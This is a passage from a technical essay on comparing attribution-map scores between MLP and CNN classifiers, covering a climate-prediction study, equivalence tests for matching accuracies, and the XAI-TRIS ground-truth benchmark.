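| Robustness (Local Lipschitz Estimate) | All methods between 0.85 and 0.93 | Large differences between methods, and lower scores overall; LRP-composite best |
| Complexity (Sparseness) | At most 0.47; salience methods slightly better | Salience methods slightly better, except LRP-α-β; DeepSHAP also weaker |
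| Localisation (Top-K) | At most 0.33; LRP-α-β best | At most 0.33; FusionGrad best, LRP-α-β second lowest, LRP-composite lowest |

"Similar" here refers mainly to how the methods rank and does not mean that the MLP and the CNN received equal scores. Most of the study's conclusions are about which method to use on a given network, and its clearest statement about which network scores higher concerns robustness.

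The shared ranking in faithfulness is also not very surprising. ROAD tests whether the top pixels contributed to the prediction, and Bommer and colleagues note that this puts sensitivity methods at a disadvantage because they measure something else. That disadvantage should appear on almost any network.

The randomisation result needs similar caution. Hedström (2024) argues that the similarity measure in this test overestimates the performance of noisy explanation methods. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so part of the sensitivity methods' lead on both networks may come from the noise. Hedström also objects to scrambling a network from the output layer downwards, as Bommer and colleagues do, because the untouched lower layers still shape the map.

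### Robustness: two statements that seem to conflict

In their results section, Bommer and colleagues write that the MLP has higher robustness scores overall and that the CNN's scores vary strongly between methods. In their discussion, they write that the CNN, unlike the MLP, shows higher scores for methods that perturb the input, "like SmoothGrad, FusionGrad, and Integrated Gradients". A reader could take this to mean that the CNN scores higher than the MLP on those methods.

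The statements are consistent if "higher" in the discussion means higher than the simpler method on the same network. On the CNN, SmoothGrad and FusionGrad, which both build on the gradient, were more robust than the plain gradient, while NoiseGrad, which perturbs only the weights, was less robust. On the MLP, the perturbation methods brought no significant improvement. "Higher" is unlikely to mean higher than the same method on the MLP, because the plotted MLP scores all lie between 0.85 and 0.93. A CNN method would have to score above 0.85 to beat its MLP counterpart, and several methods could hardly do so if the MLP scores higher overall.

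Max-pooling may explain part of the difference. A pooling unit passes importance back only to the largest of its four inputs. If the two largest inputs are almost equal, a little noise can change which one is largest, and the importance jumps to another part of the map. This cannot happen in the MLP because it has no pooling layer. SmoothGrad averages over many noisy inputs, which would smooth out such jumps and could explain why it helped the CNN. The study did not test this explanation, which it could have done by training a CNN without the pooling layer.

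### LRP-α-β and the North Atlantic

LRP-α-β had the highest localisation score on the MLP and the second lowest on the CNN, so the best-scoring method for one network can be a poor choice for another. A result from comparing networks with one explanation method may therefore not hold with a different method.

The localisation scores are hard to interpret, however. Bommer and colleagues take the low values, at most 0.33 on either network, as a sign that they may have chosen the wrong size or location for the region. Their settings suggest another reason. The region runs from 10 to 80 degrees west and from 20 to 60 degrees north, which is about 28 × 21 = 588 grid points, or 4.3 per cent of the map. Top-K uses the highest-ranked 10 per cent of grid points, which is 1,368. Even if every point in the region ranked among them, the raw score would be only 588/1,368 = 0.43. A random map would score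 about 0.043, so the highest possible skill is

$$\frac{0.43-0.043}{1-0.043}\approx 0.40 .$$

A skill of 0.33 is therefore close to the maximum. It corresponds to about 490 of the 588 points in the region, which is most of the North Atlantic. The limit is the same for both networks, so it doesn't explain why LRP-α-β changed places. It does mean that "low localisation" is a misleading description of the best methods. (The researchers also scored the MLP with Relevance Rank Accuracy, which sets $k$ to the size of the region and so has no such limit. Those scores were low as well, so many of the very highest-ranked points must lie elsewhere.)

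### Groups of pixels

Bommer and colleagues attribute the differences in complexity and localisation to the patterns the networks learn. Important pixels form clusters on the CNN's maps, whereas importance can change from one pixel to the next on the MLP's maps.

The architectures make this plausible. In the CNN, each active unit spreads the gradient backward over a 6 × 6 block of the map, and neighbouring blocks overlap, so importance appears in patches. In the MLP, each grid point has its own first-layer weights, so two neighbours can receive very different values, even with opposite signs. The grouping would then be a direct effect of architecture, and an untrained CNN should show some of it too, as the edge-like maps from Adebayo and colleagues' random filter suggest.

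Grouping does not fully explain the scores, though. Sparseness ignores position, so grouping can matter only if the values also become more or less equal, for instance because all 36 points in a patch receive moderate importance where an MLP would highlight a few. Localisation does depend on position, so grouping could make its scores less predictable. A patch of important pixels falls inside or outside the region as a whole, so a small shift can change the score considerably.

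The evidence for the grouping is also visual. The researchers show and describe maps averaged over all the runs and over 40-year periods. They did not measure the grouping, for example by correlating the importance of neighbouring pixels, or check whether methods with more grouping had different scores.

### Changes between versions

Bommer and colleagues' accepted journal manuscript gives the same numbers and conclusions as their revised preprint of March 2024. An earlier version of the preprint differs much more. In that version, the researchers divided each score by the best method's score and compared the networks by ranking the methods. They also used different metrics for faithfulness (the correlation between the total importance of random sets of pixels and the change in output after masking them) and localisation (Relevance Rank Accuracy). Their North Atlantic region was much smaller,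 at 12 degrees of longitude by 10 of latitude.

The reversal of LRP-α-β in localisation does not appear there. The method tied for second on the MLP and came third on the CNN, while FusionGrad came first on both. Complexity and localisation already differed somewhat more between the networks than the other properties, but the researchers did not yet single out robustness.

The robustness results for the CNN also changed, although both versions used the Local Lipschitz Estimate. FusionGrad ranked last and LRP-α-β second in the earlier version, but FusionGrad scored higher than LRP-α-β in the later one. Several things changed between the versions, so the cause is unclear. But if revising a study can reorder the methods on the same task, small differences in rank between an MLP and a CNN are weak evidence about architecture.

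The early tables also show that some of the methods are nearly duplicates. On the MLP, input times gradient and LRP-z had the same average score on eight of the ten metrics and almost the same score on the other two. Bommer and colleagues describe the two methods as theoretically equivalent, so when both lead in faithfulness, that is closer to one result than to two independent ones.

### Which maps and which networks

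Bommer and colleagues explained only maps that the network had predicted correctly, meaning the estimated year was within two years of the true one. This is sensible for climate research, where the aim is to learn from successful predictions. It also removes one way accuracy could affect the scores, because neither network's average includes explanations of wrong predictions. They repeated the scoring of the MLP with samples that included wrong predictions and report qualitatively the same findings.

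But the two networks do not predict the same maps correctly. The number of correct predictions varies from year to year, and if the CNN correctly predicts more maps from difficult years, its sample will contain more of them. Part of a difference in scores could then come from differences between the maps. Using the same 50 maps for both networks, drawn from those that both predict correctly, would have avoided this.

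The samples also include training data. Training maps make up 64 per cent of the dataset, so about 32 of the 50 maps in an average sample would come from the training set, and more if the networks are right more often on maps they were trained on. Networks tend to be more confident on such maps, and one architecture may memorise them better than the other. The two networks could differ in this way and still have similar test accuracy, and most of the explanations are for maps outside the test set.

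The error bars show the standard error of the mean, $s/\sqrt{50}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores across the 50 maps. For ROAD, which needs all 50 maps to produce one curve, the researchers repeated the calculation with ten different samples. The error bars indicate how much the average might change with another sample of maps from the same network, but not how much it might change with another network of the same design.

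Bommer and colleagues trained 50 networks to estimate accuracy, but they describe the explanation scores as averages over 50 maps and do not say that they scored more than one MLP and one CNN. If they scored one of each, they cannot separate the effect of architecture from seed variation, meaning differences caused only by random initialisation and data order. Suppose seed variation gives the skill score a standard deviation of 0.04. Two MLPs would then typically differ by about 0.04 × √2 ≈ 0.06. Scoring 5,000 maps per network instead of 50 would make the error bars ten times smaller, but the two MLPs would still differ by about 0.06. A CNN that scored 0.06 above an MLP could therefore look significantly better even if architecture had no effect. Scoring all 50 trained networks would have shown how large the seed variation is.

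Bommer and colleagues were aware that accuracy could distort the comparison, so they trained the networks to perform similarly. They infer that differences in accuracy did not cause the differences in explanation scores. This assumes that the test accuracies, 67 ± 4 per cent for the MLP and 71 ± 2 per cent for the CNN, are close enough not to affect the scores. The assumption matters for the robustness result because the MLP had higher robustness scores and lower average accuracy. Göller and colleagues found the same combination among CNNs of a single design, where architecture could not be the reason.

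## Testing whether two accuracies are close enough

In the climate study, Bommer and colleagues estimated accuracy over 50 trained networks as 67 ± 4 per cent for the MLP and 71 ± 2 per cent for the CNN. They also reported the root mean square error (RMSE), which measures how far the predicted years were from the true ones and gives large errors extra weight. It was 5.1 years for the MLP and 4.5 for the CNN, so the CNN did better on both measures. Whether the accuracy gap of 4 percentage points is negligible depends on how precisely they measured it and on how large a gap has to be before it affects the explanation scores.

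### Three readings of "±"

Bommer and colleagues do not define the "±". It could be the standard deviation of the networks' accuracies, the standard error of their mean, or half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The gap is 4 points in each case, but its uncertainty differs. Assume that they trained 50 networks of each kind. If the figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the gap is

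$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{50}+\frac{2^2}{50}}=0.63 .$$

If 4 and 2 are standard errors, the standard error of the gap between the two accuracies is √(4² + 2²) = 4.47. If they are half-widths of 95 per cent confidence intervals, it is 4.47/1.96 = 2.28.

| Meaning of "±" | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval (about) | 90% interval (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.63 | 2.7 to 5.3 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
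| Standard error | 4.47 | −4.8 to 12.8 | −3.4 to 11.4 |
| 95% half-width | 2.28 | −0.5 to 8.5 | 0.2 to 7.8 |

All of these intervals extend beyond 5 points, so none of the three readings establishes that the networks' accuracies are within 5 points of each other.

The 4 points are most plausibly a standard deviation. If they were the standard error of a mean over 50 MLPs, the individual MLPs would have a standard deviation of 4 × √50 ≈ 28 points. If they were the half-width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, the standard deviation would be about 14 points. Networks that differ only in their random seed rarely vary so much. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured the spread on four classification tasks and found standard deviations between 0.2 and 6.1 points. If 4 points is the standard deviation, the CNN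 was more accurate by roughly 3 to 5 points.

The overlap between the two ranges, 63 to 71 and 69 to 73, is little help in judging whether the accuracies differ. The ranges overlap whether the "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error, but the gap between the accuracies is more than six standard errors in the first case and less than one in the second. Overlap can mislead even when both ranges are proper 95 per cent intervals. If two means have equal standard errors, their intervals overlap until the means are 3.9 of those standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.8.

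### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no difference between the networks' accuracies. A large p-value can mean that the networks are equally accurate, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) used a test of this kind in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained three CNNs and a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and relates every patch to every other) to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells, then compared the CNNs' attribution maps. They measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the images into five parts and tests the network on each part after training it on the other four. The mean accuracies were between 95.8 and 96.4 per cent.

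They compared the accuracies with the Friedman test, which ranks the networks within each fold and measures how far their average ranks lie from the middle rank. With four networks, the middle rank is 2.5. If $R_1$ to $R_4$ are the average ranks over the five folds, the test statistic is

$$Q=3\left[(R_1-2.5)^2+(R_2-2.5)^2+(R_3-2.5)^2+(R_4-2.5)^2\right].$$

The test gave a $Q$ of 2.5 (p = 0.47), and Kanamugire and Djoumessi concluded that all four networks perform comparably. With only five folds, they were unlikely to reach any other conclusion. Their 1 per cent threshold requires a statistic above 11.3, and the highest possible value is 15, which occurs only if the networks rank in the same order in every fold. They planned to follow a significant result with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on pairs of networks, but those tests could not have found a significant difference. With five folds,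 the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, and the threshold after correction for six pairs was 0.0017.

Their conclusion may still be right. The widest gap, between the best CNN and the transformer, was 0.54 points. The reported means and standard deviations give a 90 per cent interval of about −0.1 to 1.1 points for that gap if the folds are treated as independent, which they are not quite, because their training sets overlap. That interval would support a claim that the accuracies differ by less than 2 points, which the Friedman test can't support because it ignores the size of the differences.

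### The two one-sided tests procedure

To show that a gap is small, a researcher has to reverse the starting assumption: the gap is too large unless the data show otherwise. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Knopov and Shvai credit to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann. It comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. For two networks, the steps are:

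1. Choose the equivalence margin $\delta$, the largest accuracy gap that will count as negligible, before seeing the results.
2. Train several networks of each kind and calculate the gap $d$ between their mean accuracies and its standard error, SE.
3. Test whether the data rule out a true gap of $-\delta$ or lower, using $t_1=(d+\delta)/\mathrm{SE}$.
4. Test whether the data rule out a true gap of $+\delta$ or higher, using $t_2=(\delta-d)/\mathrm{SE}$.
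5. Declare the accuracies equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5 per cent level.

Both tests succeed exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The confidence level is 90 per cent because each test leaves 5 per cent in one tail.

In the climate study, if we read the "±" as a standard deviation and use a margin of 5 points, $t_1$ is 9/0.63 = 14.2 and $t_2$ is 1/0.63 = 1.6. The data easily rule out an MLP advantage of 5 points but narrowly fail to rule out a CNN advantage of 5 points, because $t_2$ would have to exceed about 1.67. The procedure's p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values, about 0.06.

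A gap can also be both statistically significant and negligible. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners used a five-point scale to rate two language models that adjust sound. The 90 per cent interval for the difference in ratings was 0.002 to 0.229. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant, but it lies within the chosen margin of 0.25, so the difference counts as negligible.

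The procedure assumes that the mean accuracies are roughly normally distributed. For paired errors that are not normally distributed, *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) applies the same two tests to ranks, using the Wilcoxon test, which compares the median difference with the margin. The rank-based version still needs enough data.

Knopov and Shvai show how much data the procedure needs. They reanalysed an earlier study by Knopov that compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each, using AUC as the measure and a margin of 0.01. The observed difference was only 0.006, but its 90 per cent interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. They estimate that, even if the methods were identical, an experiment of that size would establish equivalence about 3 per cent of the time, and an 80 per cent chance would require 12 runs per method.

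Their formula for an 80 per cent chance, in its simplest form, is

$$n\ge\frac{8.56\,(s_A^2+s_B^2)}{\delta^2},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations across runs and $n$ is the number of runs of each kind. With the climate study's 4 and 2 points, a margin of 5 points requires 7 networks of each kind, a margin of 2 points requires 43, and a margin of 1 point requires 172. These figures assume that the true gap is zero. If it is 4 points, a margin of 5 requires about 124 networks of each kind, and no number is enough for a margin of 4 or less.

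The standard deviations usually come from a small pilot experiment, which often underestimates them. When Knopov and Shvai simulated pilots of five runs per method, the main experiments that followed established equivalence only 60 to 66 per cent of the time instead of the intended 80. Planning with the upper end of a confidence interval for the pilot's variance raised this to between 78 and 80 per cent, but required about 50 per cent more runs. They also advise at least five runs per method, even if the formula gives fewer.

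### Deriving the margin from the explanation score

The margin should depend on what the accuracy comparison is for. Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, compared the CNN ResNet50 with a vision transformer on images of the digestive tract and chose a margin of 3 percentage points. They reasoned that a smaller difference would not matter clinically, since a specialist reviews the output. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. Neither reason concerns attribution maps, and a 3-point gap that might not matter to a doctor could still change a faithfulness score.

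For a comparison of explanations, the margin can be calculated from the smallest score difference that the researcher would report as a finding, $m$, and the slope $\beta$ of the score on accuracy:

$$\delta=\frac{m}{|\beta|}.$$

Suppose a score difference of 0.02 would count as a finding and the score rises by 0.005 per percentage point of accuracy. The margin is then 0.02/0.005 = 4 points. If the score rises by 0.021 per point, as the alignment score does on simulated data, the margin is just under 1 point.

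An accuracy gap at the margin could by itself produce a score difference of $m$. A researcher who wants accuracy to explain no more than half of the smallest reportable difference would need to halve the margin, to 2 points in the first case. The slope is also uncertain and may differ between the two architectures, so it is safest to use the steepest plausible slope, because it gives the narrowest margin. Each explanation score has its own slope, so the same accuracy gap may be negligible for Sparseness but too large for robustness.

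Bommer and colleagues did not estimate these slopes, so it is unknown whether 5 points is a suitable margin for their study. If the slope were 0.005 per point, an accuracy difference within that margin could account for up to 0.025 of a difference in skill scores. That would matter little for robustness on the CNN, where the methods differed widely, but it is about a third of the full range of the MLP's robustness scores.

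### Seed variation and test-sample error

Two sources of error affect a measured accuracy. One is seed variation. The other is test-sample error, which arises because the test images are only a sample of those the network might meet. Knopov and Shvai separate them in a formula. If every network gets its own fresh test sample, the variance of the gap between architectures $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d)=\frac{\sigma_A^2+v_A}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2+v_B}{n_B},$$

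where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between seeds and $v$ the variance from the choice of test images. A larger test set reduces only $v$. Training more networks reduces both terms, but only because each network has its own test images.

Accuracy can vary considerably between seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Knopov and Shvai, found that variation from data sampling and arbitrary training choices is often as large as reported improvements. Knopov and Shvai examined 1,000 small CNNs on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed. The mean accuracy was 48.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The distribution was lopsided, with a tenth of the networks at least 2 points below the median and the worst 8 points below. A study with five seeds could easily miss these poor runs or let one of them dominate the average, so the accuracy of every run is worth reporting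 alongside the mean.

Researchers almost always test all their networks on the same images. The variation between runs then measures the uncertainty of the accuracy gap on those images. This is the right uncertainty for a claim about that test set, but it leaves out how the gap might change on a new one. On one language task, 82 per cent of the test items were answered correctly by all 25 networks, so their accuracies varied much less than they would have on 25 separate test sets. Adding the test-sample variance to the seed variance would have raised the number of runs needed to establish equivalence on that test set from 5 to 20.

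The climate study's standard error of 0.63 points likewise covers only seed variation. Its test set has 1,288 maps. If these were independent, the test-sample error of a single MLP's accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times0.33}{1288}}=0.013,$$

or 1.3 points. Averaging over 50 MLPs does little to reduce the part of this error that comes from easy or difficult maps, because all 50 networks receive the same ones. The error partly cancels in the gap between MLP and CNN if both find the same maps difficult.

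The maps are not independent either. They come from 8 climate runs of 161 years each, and natural fluctuations can last several years, so neighbouring maps from one run may be similarly easy or difficult. A common correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is now the number of maps in a run and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same run. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives a factor of 1 + 160 × 0.01 = 2.6. The 1,288 maps would then carry as much information as about 495 independent ones, and the error of 1.3 points would become 2.1.

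A simple remedy is to calculate the accuracy gap separately for each of the 8 runs and base the confidence interval on those 8 values. The runs all have the same external influences, so the result would apply to new runs under those influences but not to a different future climate. Asare and colleagues had a similar problem with near-duplicate images in their data, and they kept each group of duplicates within a single fold.

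### McNemar's paired test

When two networks classify the same images, comparing their answers image by image gives a more precise result than comparing two percentages. Suppose an MLP and a CNN classify 1,000 images as follows:

| | CNN right | CNN wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **MLP right** | 650 | 40 |
| **MLP wrong** | 70 | 240 |

The MLP is right on 690 images (69 per cent) and the CNN on 720 (72 per cent). An unpaired test treats these as results from two separate sets of images, which gives the 3-point gap a standard error of 2.04 points and a p-value of 0.14.

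McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 110 images on which exactly one network is right. If the networks were equally accurate, each should win about half of these. With $b$ = 70 wins for the CNN and $c$ = 40 for the MLP,

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{30^2}{110}=8.2,$$

which gives a p-value of 0.004. The paired test therefore reveals a difference that the unpaired test misses. The other 890 images add nothing to the gap, because both networks are right or both are wrong.

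The same counts can also be used to test equivalence. For $n$ images, Asare and colleagues give the paired standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

The paired standard error is 1.04 points, about half the unpaired value, and the 90 per cent interval for the difference in accuracy is 1.3 to 4.7 points. The two accuracies differ significantly but are equivalent within a margin of 5 points. The data do not show equivalence within 4 points, because the interval extends above 4.

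Asare and colleagues first tested their networks on 400 images and could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. The CNN alone was right on 11 images and the transformer alone on 5. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the 90 per cent interval for the accuracy gap reached 3.25 points, just beyond their equivalence margin of 3 points. They then ran five-fold cross-validation on all 4,000 images and established equivalence, with a gap of 0.43 points and an interval of −0.33 to 1.18. The first test alone would not have justified calling the networks equivalent, even though that conclusion turned out to be correct.

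McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks, and its p-value does not include seed variation, so another MLP and CNN might give a different result on the same images. Researchers with 50 networks of each kind can keep the advantage of pairing without relying on a single pair of seeds. For every climate map, they can calculate the share of MLPs and the share of CNNs that classify it correctly, take the difference, and then average the differences within each run.

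### Per-class accuracy and loss

Two networks with nearly equal overall accuracy can differ widely on individual classes. In Asare and colleagues' cross-validation, the two networks' overall accuracies were 92.1 and 91.7 per cent, but the CNN recognised 94.8 per cent of the polyp images and the transformer 88.6 per cent. The transformer did better on ulcerative colitis, recognising 97.2 per cent of the images against the CNN's 93.4, so the two gaps largely cancel in the overall accuracy.

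The polyp gap matters because they scored localisation on polyps. On 500 further polyp images, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the polyp 87 per cent of the time for the CNN and 73 per cent for the transformer. The networks were equivalent in overall accuracy but not clearly matched on the class that the maps explained. Their accuracies were closer on these 500 images, at 97.8 per cent for the CNN and 95.8 per cent for the transformer, so recognition alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference in localisation. Kanamugire and Djoumessi avoided part of this problem by scoring maps only for 100 images that all their models classified correctly.

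In the climate study, where the classes are decades, comparing accuracy by class would show whether the CNN's lead is spread evenly or comes from a few decades. Each decade has at most 80 test maps, so these comparisons would be much less precise than the overall one. They can reveal a large difference in accuracy but can't establish that the two accuracies are within a few points of each other.

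Loss is a useful second check because accuracy records only whether the top class is right. The usual loss for classifiers is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the true class. Suppose two networks are both right on 70 per cent of images. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.95 when it is right and 0.02 when it is wrong. The second gives it 0.55 when it is right and 0.20 when it is wrong. Their losses are 1.21 and 0.90, so the more confident network has the higher loss. This difference in confidence could also make their deletion-based faithfulness scores differ.

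A similar loss doesn't guarantee similar confidence, because different sets of probabilities can give the same average loss. It is best to also report average confidence and calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match how often the network is right. These figures need to be measured on enough images. On Asare and colleagues' 400 test images, which network appeared better calibrated depended on how they grouped the predictions. On all 4,000, the two networks had practically the same calibration error (0.021 and 0.023) and loss (0.265 and 0.272).

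### Ways to obtain a matched pair

If the accuracies are too far apart, the most direct solution is to tune one network until its accuracy matches the other's, for example by making the MLP wider or giving the CNN fewer training images. Tuning can close large gaps and leaves both networks fully trained, but it changes the training recipe or the size of the network, which may itself affect the explanation score. It can also take a lot of computing time, because each setting must be trained with several seeds to measure its average accuracy. A researcher who tries many settings on the test set will also tend to pick one that matches by luck.

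Early stopping takes less computation because it needs no extra training, and it keeps the architecture and data the same. The researcher saves the CNN at regular intervals during training and uses the version whose accuracy equals the MLP's. But this compares a finished MLP with an unfinished CNN, which may have lower confidence and less developed features than any CNN that people would use. Accuracy can also fluctuate during training. In one of Asare and colleagues' runs, the transformer's validation accuracy fell to 85 per cent at the tenth pass through the data, although its best result came at the twentieth. A single saved version may therefore match only because of a temporary dip, so the accuracy should stay near the target over several successive versions.

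Without changing the training recipe, the researcher could train each architecture from many seeds and score only the networks with accuracies between 68 and 70 per cent. If the climate study's "±" is a standard deviation and the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, about 9 of 50 MLPs and 12 of 50 CNNs should fall in that range. This discards most of the networks and leaves unusually good MLPs and unusually poor CNNs. Some of those CNNs may come from runs that went wrong, like those in the lower tail of Knopov and Shvai's collection, and their maps may be unusual too.

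Networks selected for their accuracy also tend to score closer to their group's average on new images. The average CNN in the climate study scores 71 per cent. Suppose half of the variance in accuracy among CNNs is luck with the particular test maps. CNNs chosen because they scored 69 per cent would be expected to score about 70 on new maps, while the chosen MLPs would be expected to fall below 69, so part of the accuracy gap would reopen.

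Regression adjustment uses all the networks and adjusts for accuracy in the analysis. The researcher calculates the explanation score of each network and fits

$$\text{score}_i=a+\gamma\,\text{CNN}_i+\beta\,\text{accuracy}_i+\text{error}_i,$$

where $\text{CNN}_i$ is 1 for a CNN and 0 for an MLP. The coefficient $\gamma$ estimates the difference in score at equal accuracy. If seed variation gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.04, then with 50 networks of each kind and the climate study's spread in accuracy, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.0013 per point. Over a gap of 4 points, that adds an uncertainty of about 0.005 to the adjusted difference, which is small enough to be useful.

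This method requires scoring 100 networks instead of 2, and it relies on a model that may be wrong. The equation assumes a straight line with the same slope for both architectures, though adding an interaction term lets the slopes differ. The accuracies of the two groups must overlap, or the result is an extrapolation. Random error in the measured accuracies also flattens the estimated slope, so the adjustment tends to be too small. The slope comes from differences between seeds, which may not affect maps the same way differences between architectures do.

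Regression is usually the best of these options when the accuracy gap is small and there are many trained networks, because it uses every network and gives an uncertainty for the adjusted difference. If the gap is so large that the groups' accuracies don't overlap, only tuning or early stopping can produce comparable networks, and using both gives some protection against the side effects of either.

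Any matched set needs its own equivalence test on data not used to select it. The climate study's validation maps would be a poor basis for selection because they come from the same 32 runs as the training maps, so one architecture could do better on them by memorising features of those runs. It would be safer to select the networks using four of the eight held-out runs and test their equivalence on the other four, although showing equivalence with only four runs would require a wide margin or a very consistent gap.

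## Comparisons on images with known answers

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a network may classify a photograph partly by its background, so an outline of the object isn't necessarily the correct attribution map. The North Atlantic region in the climate study had the same weakness. A researcher who makes the images can put the class information only in certain pixels, which then form a ground-truth mask for scoring any map.

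*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduces a benchmark of this kind and uses it to score explanations of a linear model, an MLP and a CNN.

### Tetrominoes on three backgrounds

Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and combines a background with one or two tetrominoes, figures made of four square blocks. In most of the tasks the image is a weighted sum,

$$x=\alpha\cdot\text{shape}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{background},$$

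where $\alpha$ sets how visible the shape is. There are four tasks, each with two classes:

1. Linear: a T near the top left corner marks one class, and an L near the bottom right corner marks the other.
2. Multiplicative: the shapes and positions are the same, but the image is (1 − α · shape) · background, so the shape scales the background under it. On white noise this changes how much the pixels vary but not their average, and a weighted sum of pixels can't detect it.
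3. Moved shapes (RIGID in the benchmark): a smaller T or L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
4. XOR: both shapes appear in fixed positions, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two signs match, so neither shape reveals it alone.

The background is white noise (every pixel is independent), correlated noise (white noise blurred until neighbouring pixels resemble each other), or a photograph from ImageNet.

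The mask normally contains the pixels of the shapes in the image. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it contains both shapes' positions in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. Ignoring a slight blur at the shapes' edges, the mask covers 512 of the 4,096 pixels (12.5 per cent) in the three tasks with fixed positions and 64 (1.6 per cent) when the shapes move.

### Suppressor variables

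On correlated noise, pixels outside the mask can help a network even though they contain no information about the class. Such pixels are called suppressor variables. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two pixels,

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,$$

where $s$ is the class signal and $d$ is background. Suppose $s$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If the pixels are (4, 3), the model can subtract the second from the first and get +1. If they are (2, 3), it gets −1. The second pixel alone says nothing about the class, but without it the model can't remove the background from the first.

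The model's weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient map faithfully gives both pixels the same absolute importance. Clark and colleagues nevertheless count importance on a suppressor as a false positive, because people who use explanations often want to know which features are related to the outcome. A biologist who chose a highlighted suppressor gene as a drug target would waste money. A map can therefore score well on faithfulness and badly against a mask, or the reverse.

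Suppressors can also cause a more accurate model to get a lower explanation score. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) plots a version of the two-pixel problem in which the signal is ±1 and the background has a standard deviation of 1 in both pixels, with a correlation of 0.8. The best model gives the second pixel −0.8 times the weight of the first, which works out to an accuracy of 95 per cent. A model that ignores the second pixel is right 84 per cent of the time, but gets a perfect explanation score because its gradient map puts all its importance on the informative pixel. The best model's map puts only 1/1.8 = 56 per cent there.

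### Importance mass accuracy and earth mover's distance

The percentage in that example is one of the benchmark's two main scores. Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of all absolute importance that falls inside the mask $M$:

$$\mathrm{IMA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}|\Phi_i|}{\sum_i|\Phi_i|}.$$

A score of 1 means that all the importance falls inside the mask. A map that gives every pixel the same importance gets a score equal to the mask's share of the image, which is about 0.125 for the fixed shapes and 0.016 for the moved ones.

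IMA ignores how far misplaced importance is from the mask. The earth mover's distance (EMD) takes this into account by treating importance as piles of earth and calculating the least work needed to spread them evenly over the mask. The benchmark turns this cost into a score,

$$\mathrm{EMD}=1-\frac{\mathrm{OT}(|\Phi|,M)}{\delta_{\max}},$$

where OT is the cost (amount of importance times distance moved) and $\delta_{\max}$ is the greatest distance between two pixels. Take a row of five pixels with only the first in the mask. A map with half its importance on pixel 1 and half on pixel 5 has to move 0.5 over a distance of 4, at a cost of 2, and scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If the misplaced half is on pixel 2, the cost is 0.5 and the score 0.875. The IMA is 0.5 in both cases.

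In practice, EMD scores fall in a narrow range. Clark and colleagues report that a map of random numbers averages about 0.7 for the moved shapes and 0.875 for the others, so a perfect map doesn't score much higher than a useless one. They suggest rescaling the score against random maps in future work, much as Bommer and colleagues do with their skill score.

### Three models and an 80 per cent threshold

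The linear model has a single layer and can solve only the linear task. The MLP has four fully connected layers. The CNN has four convolutional layers with 4, 8, 16 and 32 filters, each followed by max-pooling. Clark and colleagues train all three for 500 passes through the data at the same learning rate and keep the version of each with the lowest validation loss. They train each model five times for each task and background, so their results don't depend on a single random seed.

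They treat a model as having learned the task if its test accuracy is at least 80 per cent. They tried 20 values of $\alpha$ for each task and background, and chose one at which the models' average accuracy reached this threshold. The MLP and the CNN always receive images with the same $\alpha$, but the CNN is often much more accurate. This table lists the average accuracies, ordered by the gap between the two models.

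| Task and background | $\alpha$ | MLP (%) | CNN (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, correlated noise | 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| XOR, white noise | 0.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| XOR, photographs | 0.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| Linear, correlated noise | 0.02 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −0.1 |
| Multiplicative, photographs | 0.3 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 0.1 |
| Moved shapes, correlated noise | 0.375 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
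| Linear, white noise | 0.03 | 87.9 | 90.1 | 2.2 |
| Linear, photographs | 0.1 | 86.2 | 93.9 | 7.7 |
| Moved shapes, photographs | 0.6 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 7.9 |
| Multiplicative, correlated noise | 0.04 | 89.2 | 98.5 | 9.3 |
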